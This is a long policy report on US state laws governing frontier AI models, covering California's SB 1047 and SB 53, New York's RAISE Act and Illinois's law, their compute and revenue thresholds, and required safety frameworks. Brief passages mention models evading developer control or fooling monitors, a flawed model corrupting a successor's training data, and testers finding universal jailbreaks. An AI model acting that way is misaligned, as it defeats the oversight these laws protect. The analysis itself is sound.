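# What US State AI Laws Have Taught About Regulating Frontier Systems

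## The state laws and what can count as evidence from them

Congress has passed no general AI statute, so most American rules written specifically for AI come from state legislatures. Many of these laws address ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring software, companion chatbots and faked campaign videos. A smaller group addresses frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, and the risk that one contributes to a disaster. California enacted the first such law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed within about nine months.

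Other measures fared worse. Governors vetoed some, federal courts blocked others, and Colorado replaced its best-known AI law before any of its duties took effect. Analysts often call the states laboratories for this reason. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, presents the states as test beds whose results should inform a federal law. However, the state laws provide little to measure and little to compare it with, and an experiment needs both.

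### Why the states went first

A state can regulate business without permission from Congress. Its legislature passes a bill, the governor signs or vetoes it, and a signed bill binds companies unless it conflicts with the US Constitution or federal law. When federal law displaces state law, this is called preemption, but there has been little federal law on AI safety that could preempt state laws. The Trump administration turned federal policy towards deregulation in 2025, according to CSIS, and in December of that year the president ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Two drafts in Congress would override state laws, though neither has become law. The House draft, from June 2026, would preempt them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan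 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and Stan reported on the Senate draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

States had filled such gaps before. Built In, a technology publication, points to Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law and California's 2018 consumer privacy law. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, and then convened a group of experts. The bill that followed their report, SB 53, was "much narrower than its predecessor", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom, on signing it, called it a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's AI law, said at its signing,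 "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act" (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

### How one state's law reaches the whole country

Usually the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforces these laws by suing the company and asking a judge to impose a civil penalty (a fine that requires no criminal conviction). Under SB 53, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it. Some other state laws also let harmed individuals sue, which is called a private right of action. SB 53 gives the general public no such right, but it lets certain employees sue over retaliation for reporting dangers. Companies report dangerous incidents to a separate body, the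 California Office of Emergency Services.

Unlike a state law about restaurants, a state law about frontier AI can affect people far outside the state, because a frontier developer generally builds one model and offers it everywhere. California's SB 53 attaches its duties to whoever trains the model, and its definition of a developer doesn't mention where the company has its offices or computers. When the law requires a company to post a safety document on its website, people in Ohio can read it too. A company could in principle withdraw from California, but the state is a very large market, and several leading developers have their headquarters there.

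Lawmakers told Dougherty that California, New York and Illinois hold roughly 20 percent of the US population but 40 percent of its AI market. The market figure is the lawmakers' own estimate and deserves some caution, but people outside the legislatures also support the conclusion they draw from it, that three states can set a de facto national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reached much the same view, and OpenAI's representative told Illinois senators that aligned state laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel".

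Some of the similarity between state laws comes from copying. New York's legislature passed a RAISE Act that differed markedly from California's law, SB 53, and the governor agreed to approve it only if it was changed. By March 2026 an amendment had brought it into line with SB 53, with a few exceptions such as a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a rapid case of the "Sacramento Effect", the tendency of California's rules to spread.

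### Whom the frontier laws cover, and which risks

The three frontier laws share their core definitions, which KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about four months. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the training into stages.

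A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million, from all sources, in the preceding calendar year. The heavier duties depend on this revenue test. Under SB 53, only large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and only they face the act's civil penalties.

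Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
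- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, as well as lawful activity of the federal government. It also does not count a fall in a company's share value as damage.

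The definition leaves out many harms. A chatbot could encourage one teenager after another towards self-harm without any single incident reaching the threshold, and a hiring tool could discriminate against thousands of applicants without causing any of the listed harms. States that have addressed harms like these have done so through separate statutes, and the court rulings in the table below all concern statutes of that kind.

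### The main measures

The table is current as of December 2026. Entries in the last column that report a lawsuit or ruling are current as of the date given.

| Measure | Date | Type of duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Safety protocols, shutdown capability and audits for the largest models | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 1, 2026 |
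| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Close to SB 53, plus yearly independent audits | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Signed May 2024 | Reasonable care against discrimination by AI in important decisions | Replaced May 2026; never took effect |
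| Colorado SB 26-189 | Signed May 2026 | Documentation, notices and consumer rights for automated decisions | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, unless litigation delays it |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Passed February 2025 | Reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk AI | Vetoed March 2025 |
| Utah SB 149 | Signed March 2024 | Disclosure that a customer is dealing with generative AI | In force since May 2024; narrowed 2025 |
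| California SB 243 | Signed October 2025 | Disclosure and self-harm safeguards for companion chatbots | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| California AB 1064 | Passed September 2025 | Limits on offering companion chatbots to children | Vetoed October 2025 |
| California AB 2655 and AB 2839 | Signed September 2024 | Removal, labeling or prohibition of deceptive election deepfakes | Struck down by a federal court, August 2025 |
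| Minnesota election deepfake law | Signed May 2023 | Criminal penalties for spreading certain deepfakes before an election | Under challenge by X Corp. from April 2025 |

Of the three frontier laws, only California's binds anyone yet. Illinois's act takes effect at the start of 2027, but many of its substantive duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Colorado's replacement law has a firm start date, but its rules are unfinished. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups were still asking the attorney general to revise his draft in late October 2026.

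### Three questions to put to each law

The questions of what the law costs, whether the state can enforce it, and whether it makes AI systems safer each need a different kind of answer.

The best source on what these laws cost a company would be its accounts of staff hours spent on the required documents, auditors' fees, and releases it postponed or withheld from a state. Those numbers would need to be compared with what the company would have spent and released without the law. California's legislature found, in the opening section of SB 53, that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice. If a company would have written the document anyway, only the additional work the law required should count as a cost of the law.

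Judging whether a law is enforceable requires a case, ideally one in which the attorney general sues, the company contests the claim and a judge decides what the statute means. A settlement or a formal demand for documents would also help. The absence of cases is poor evidence either way, because it could mean that every company complied or that nobody was checking.

Safety benefits are the hardest to find evidence for. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is 2 percent without a law and 1 percent with it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 82 percent without the law and 90 percent with it, so a decade's record of disasters would hardly show that the law had halved the risk. The evidence has to come from earlier steps that a developer would not have taken without the law, such as delaying a release, adding a safeguard or repairing a fault. Showing that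 the developer would not have taken the step anyway is much harder than showing that it took it.

SB 53 can also be judged by a more modest standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. On this account, SB 53 is meant to draw out information about risks that later policy can use, so the law could succeed without directly preventing anything. But the information will come slowly. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start producing yearly incident summaries until January 1, 2027. The summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, and the act exempts the underlying reports from public records requests.

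### Why these are weak experiments

There are too few companies for a clean test, which would apply a law to some developers, leave similar developers alone, and compare the two groups. KPMG judged in August 2026 that only a few companies and models may meet the thresholds, though it thought the number could rise rapidly by 2030. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, since developers seldom disclose how much computing they use, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* names Anthropic and Google among the companies the law covers. Even on a generous count, the group is so small that one company's change of strategy could outweigh the effect of a statute.

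There is also no untreated group to compare against. Economists who study minimum wages can compare workers on two sides of a state border. Anthropic does not train one Claude for California and another for Texas, so a change made to comply with SB 53 would reach users in both states. That national reach makes a state law powerful, but it also means that a comparison between the states would find nothing even if SB 53 had changed Claude a great deal.

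The remaining option is to compare the same companies before and after a law, but much else changed over the same period. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises from May 2024. The European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice cover more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws. CSIS found the same core measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and steps to reduce the risk. During 2026 the federal government also agreed to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If one of these companies improved its testing that year, California's law would be only one of several possible causes.

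Politics skews the sample further. CSIS observed that the most demanding state proposals failed, while the moderate ones, which resemble what industry already does, became law. This pattern is good evidence about what a legislature can pass but weaker evidence about what works, because the provisions that survived are the ones least likely to change a company's behavior. If SB 53 proves to have had small effects, that will not show that SB 1047 would have had small effects too.

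The laws also keep changing while people study them. New York rewrote its act before it took effect. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026, less than nine months after SB 53 began to apply, Newsom directed state agencies to recommend new safety plans, which are expected to include outside evaluators and broader incident reporting. A before-and-after study of SB 53 may therefore have little time to observe the law's effects before the rules change.

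Some useful questions can still be answered without a comparison group, such as whether a company can meet a 15-day reporting deadline or whether a judge will uphold a particular clause.

### Four grades of evidence

The strongest evidence is observed conduct, which establishes what a company did but not why. It includes a framework on a company's website, a report filed with a state office, or a complaint on a court docket. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, and anyone can check a published framework against that list.

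Court rulings are authoritative on a narrower question, whether the state may apply the law. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing SB 24-205 on April 27, 2026, after xAI sued and the US Department of Justice joined on its side. The order has no bearing on whether the law would have reduced discrimination. A judge can also halt enforcement without deciding whether a law is constitutional, so the judge's reasons matter more than the result.

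Official estimates come from public bodies with less at stake, but they are still forecasts, and analysts often make them in a hurry. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) is dated May 4, three days after lawmakers introduced the bill and ten days before the governor signed it. The staff labeled their analysis preliminary "due to time constraints" and based it on the bill as introduced. A fiscal note also mainly covers the state's own budget rather than what companies will spend.

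Predictions by interested parties are the weakest grade of evidence and by far the most common. They come from supporters as well as opponents, and include the lawmakers' figure of 40 percent of the AI market. Independent sources are hard to find in such a small field. The contributors and advisers to *Trust but Verify* include people who have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports. Such testimony is still useful, since often only the developer knows what compliance costs it. It makes sense to record who predicted what, and when, and then wait for the results. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected in May 2026 that Illinois would make auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The first audits should show whether it was right. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies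 also warned that SB 24-205 would drive business out of Colorado. That prediction can't be tested, because Colorado replaced the law before it took effect.

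## Deciding which developers and models to cover

California and New York each began with a strict frontier AI bill and ended with a milder law. Much of the debate was about which models are dangerous enough to regulate and how a state can recognize them before they do harm. Both states settled on tests that combine the amount of computation used to train a model with the developer's revenue. These tests are easy to state but poorly suited to some developers.

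### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

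Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut down training and every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include tests for whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

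SB 1047 also set a standard of conduct, its most demanding feature. It required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred them from releasing a model if such a risk remained. Reasonable care comes from negligence law, where a court asks what a careful person would have done in the same position. One of the four factors the bill gave judges to weigh was how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so a company that fell behind its rivals on safety would have had a harder time in court.

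An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the attorney general could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, and 30 percent for a later violation. KQED's *California Blinks* reports that Wiener had already removed text that would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred. The final bill still let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to stop a violation.

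### Newsom's veto and the replies

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe and that California might have to act alone. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He thought the bill covered too little, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it covered too much, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading and could keep pace with them.

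*Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, answers the complaint about use by arguing that once a developer has built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce limits on what users do with it, let alone limits on the system itself. This is a strong reply for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because the same general-purpose model can draft a birthday message and explain how to grow a pathogen, and a person planning an attack will not declare a high-risk use. The reply is much weaker for a harm such as biased hiring, where the danger depends on the use, but SB 1047 did not address that kind of harm.

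The complaint about small models is harder to answer. A model trained only on biological data might be dangerous at a small fraction of 10^26 operations. The state agency could have lowered the operation threshold but not the $100 million floor, so cheap specialized models would have stayed outside the law. But the veto left both small and large models unregulated. Legal Dive reported Wiener's response that developers of a powerful technology now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

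People who wanted regulation disagreed about how much they had lost with the veto. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the final bill a promising first step, according to KQED. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, told KQED that amendments had weakened it so much that its value was mainly symbolic.

### From the veto to a disclosure law

The experts Newsom convened after the veto, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill, but it found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The evidence was still partial,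 and experts disagreed about whether large-scale harm was months or decades away.

In response to this uncertainty, the report recommended policies that produce evidence: published safety information, incident reports, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. Legislators could adopt these straight away, without first deciding how much risk is unreasonable. These recommendations are the main link between the veto and SB 53.

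Bommasani and colleagues compared four things a law could measure: the developer's size, the resources used to build the model, the model's results on tests of dangerous capabilities, and its effect in the world, such as its number of users. Test results match the danger best, but they exist only after training, and user numbers exist only after release, so a duty that applies before training cannot depend on either. The great advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate its training computation in advance. But computation is a poor guide to risk, and the researchers advised against using it alone. They suggested an easily applied first filter, followed by closer scrutiny of the developers it selects. They also warned against generic measures of company size, because a small company such as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, can build an influential model, while a huge company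 in another industry may only be experimenting.

SB 53 follows some of this advice by combining a compute test with a revenue test, so it does not cover a large retailer that does only a little AI work. But the DeepSeek problem remains, and SB 53 has no second stage for examining a model's capabilities before deciding whether the law covers it.

Like SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, SB 53 uses a 10^26 threshold and takes no account of how people use the model. He could probably accept the threshold in 2025 because the consequences of crossing it were lighter. If SB 53 covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer has to do some paperwork, whereas SB 1047 would have exposed it to a lawsuit over reasonable care. His point about small models still stands. The legislature acknowledged it in SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA, writing that models from smaller companies may come to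 pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

Between the two bills, California dropped the shutdown requirement, the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk, the Board of Frontier Models, and a rule that operators of large computing clusters check who their customers are. The duty of care survives only as an unenforceable statement of intent that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

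Legislators cut more from SB 53 during the summer of 2025. The July version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), included committee amendments that would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, set the revenue threshold at $100 million and required audits from 2030. It also would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer. By September, according to the same committee, amendments meant to satisfy opponents had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Instead of the attorney general changing the definitions, the Department of Technology would advise the legislature on them each year. However, the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from 100 people to 50, which brings more risks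 within the law.

### How New York's bill came to match California's law

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) combined the 10^26 threshold with a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made with more than $5 million of compute through knowledge distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities. The duties applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. These companies had to publish a safety protocol and put safeguards in place, and they could not deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

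Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection has some merit, because the bill never defined unreasonable risk and lacked SB 1047's list of factors for a judge to weigh. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness in ordinary negligence cases, and an amendment could have defined the term and kept the ban.

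Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53, City & State New York (2025) reported. Legislators resisted at first, then won some additions. A New York governor can sign a bill once the legislature agrees to pass changes later, in a chapter amendment. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, and the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

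The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the June text and substitutes SB 53's definitions. It removes the spending test, the distillation clause and, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out, the ban on deploying a model that poses unreasonable risk. Cooley also says the amendment dropped an audit requirement, but the June text contained none. That requirement was in the bill as introduced, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

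Without the ban, a developer that finds a serious risk can still release its model if it is honest about the risk and follows its own frontier AI framework. If the developer has promised in that framework to hold back models above some level of danger, releasing one would break the law. The state lets each company choose that level.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
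|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or a large fine-tune of such a model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Company test for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million spent on computation for frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
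| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10 percent of training compute cost, where there is harm or imminent danger | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

### Working out whether a model is over the line

A common estimate of the number of operations used in training is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for any one token, only those active parameters count in the formula.

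Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 80 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations is 4 percent below the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. But the computing used for the developer's later training and other material modifications counts too. If these add 10 percent, the total is 1.056 × 10^26, and the model is a frontier model. A developer near the threshold could therefore cross it months after the original training, perhaps when the model is already on sale.

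The formula also leaves out the computation used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task many times and training then favors the successful attempts. The statutes refer to computing for reinforcement learning but don't define exactly what that includes. For a model this close to the threshold, the definition could decide whether the law applies.

Coverage under SB 1047 and the June RAISE bill also depended on the price of computation. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Training with 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, training costs about $139 million, and both bills would cover the model. At $1 an hour, it costs $69 million, and neither would. As prices fell, models trained with the same number of operations would therefore have dropped out of coverage. A fixed operation threshold has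 the opposite problem, because more companies cross it as computation gets cheaper, including some that are no longer near the frontier.

### Cases that test the thresholds

Suppose a company distills a frontier model by training a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens of its output. The training takes 8.4 × 10^24 operations, about 8 percent of SB 53's threshold. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation, and a small model trained from scratch is hard to describe as a modification of the larger one, so the law probably doesn't cover it. At $2 per chip-hour, the training costs about $12 million, well above the $5 million line in New York's June bill. But that bill applied only to companies that had spent $100 million on computation for frontier models. It would have covered a powerful small model distilled by a leading developer, but not the same model distilled by a rival that had spent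 less.

Much of the progress between the veto and the California Report came from letting models compute for longer while they answer, as with OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. None of that computation counts towards the 10^26-operation training threshold. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can therefore differ greatly in capability, depending on how long each works on a problem. Counting the computation used for reinforcement learning closes part of this gap, since developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length.

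SB 53's revenue test exempts well-funded laboratories with little revenue from the law's heavier duties. A laboratory that raises $3 billion from investors, sells nothing and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one. It need only publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, and it faces no civil penalty if it fails to. Both SB 1047 and the June RAISE bill would have applied to it in full, because their thresholds were based on spending. The revenue test also lags, since a company whose revenue jumps from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 takes on the heavier duties only in January 2028. A laboratory that can pay for 10^26 operations can surely pay someone to write a framework, which weakens the usual defense of a revenue test, that it spares companies that cannot afford to comply.

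Foreign developers of open-weight models publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download and run them. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, California's SB 53 may apply to these developers wherever they are based. New York covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying, so posting one where New Yorkers can download it probably counts. On paper, a Chinese company above both thresholds has the same duties as OpenAI, though collecting a penalty from it could be difficult. Foreign developers are more likely to avoid these duties by staying below the compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that a given level of performance now takes less computation, and a foreign developer that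 gets close to the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties under either law.

Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. A company that downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards using little computation is therefore probably not covered. SB 1047 required the original developer to take reasonable care over modified copies too, but SB 53 has no matching rule.

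### Who is covered, and how firm the count is

No state has published a list of covered developers. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google are probably covered, but outsiders usually have to guess how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it was trained on. In the worked example, a 25 percent error in either direction in the token estimate puts training compute anywhere from 7.2 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a range too wide to determine whether the law applies.

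The companies know their own totals, but SB 53 doesn't require them to declare whether they are covered. Bommasani and colleagues warn about this arrangement, citing an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it applied to them. The result was "null compliance", in which outsiders could not tell whether a company that disclosed nothing was breaking the rule or exempt from it.

It is much clearer who is not covered. Opponents of the June RAISE bill cited 9,000 startups, and the commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* replied that none of them would have to do anything. The bill's $100 million spending test makes that very plausible. The amended law has no such test, but training with 10^26 operations costs more than almost any startup can afford.

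New York should soon provide a better count. Once the amended act takes effect in January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of those that file. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The list will omit laboratories with little revenue because they don't count as large frontier developers.

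California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check, and it may propose tests based on capabilities. The European Union's AI Act already combines a compute threshold with other criteria. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. Regulators can also consider benchmark results and numbers of users, and a scientific panel can flag models that the threshold misses. California's department can only advise, so the 10^26 threshold will remain until the state legislature changes it.

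## Requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports

SB 53 lets each large frontier developer set its own safety standard, so the law's effect depends on what developers promise and how easily they can withdraw those promises. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this a "very light-touch approach".

### What a framework must contain

According to the text in AGORA, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The ten topics it has to address are:

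- drawing on national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
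- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- protecting the parameters of unreleased models against theft and tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- running the company so that staff actually follow these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

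The words "comply with" turn a company policy into a legal duty. But the developer only has to describe its approach, and the act doesn't set a minimum for any of the ten topics. A company could cover one by writing that it will consult outside experts when it sees fit.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", which the act does not define, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The rule does not require the developer to publish a change before acting on it. On a literal reading, a company could loosen a safeguard on March 1, release a model under the looser rule on March 2, and publish the change on March 31.

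### Model reports, confidential summaries and redactions

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most product pages already include this information.

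Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document developers usually publish with a new model.

Some system cards go well beyond that minimum. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, and found six complete ones. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to summarize its own assessments and say how much outsiders were involved, but not to publish what the outsiders found.

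The transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to a third party. For models it uses internally, a large developer instead sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office must let only staff who need the information see the summaries, which are exempt from public records requests.

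Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the act doesn't specify what developers should disclose about internal use. They propose disclosing which tasks the models do, how long the models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. A flawed model that helps build its successor could corrupt the successor's training data, and nobody outside the company could notice. Charnock and colleagues accept that such details could help competitors and attackers, so they suggest publishing broad summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outsiders.

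SB 53 handles the same problem in published documents by allowing redactions. A developer may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It doesn't need the state's approval beforehand, but it must keep the full text for five years and describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The redaction rule probably matters less than it seems, because a developer that only has to publish a summary can leave out details without redacting anything. For example, OpenAI described its account of cybersecurity safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex card as a public summary of a longer internal report, and withheld details that could help attackers.

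Finally, the act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. The act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with the framework, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework could still be breaking the law.

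### What the companies published

Anthropic was the first to publish its framework, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It uses a tiered system to judge how capable a model is in each area. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a separate, voluntary document.

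OpenAI now has a similar arrangement. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect, and kept its existing Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own safety practice. The company wrote the new framework for regulators and the older one for itself, and the two differ markedly.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
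|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Thresholds | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; still exploratory for manipulation |
| Safeguards | Specified types of safeguard at High; a halt to development at Critical | "Appropriate" measures; no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
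| Internal use | Safeguards against misalignment when a model with High cyber capability is in large-scale internal use | Covered "in some cases" |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* suits SB 53 better in one respect, because it adopts the law's much lower threshold for what counts as a disaster. Its upper two cyber tiers repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word but omit most of the specific consequences. To prove a violation, the attorney general would have to show that a safeguard was not "appropriate" or that the remaining risk was unacceptable, and OpenAI makes both judgments itself. On internal use, SB 53 calls for an approach to catastrophic risk in general and mentions evasion of oversight as one example, while OpenAI's document covers only that example, and only in some cases.

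Even the more specific document leaves OpenAI a good deal of freedom. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that the 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". One clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection.

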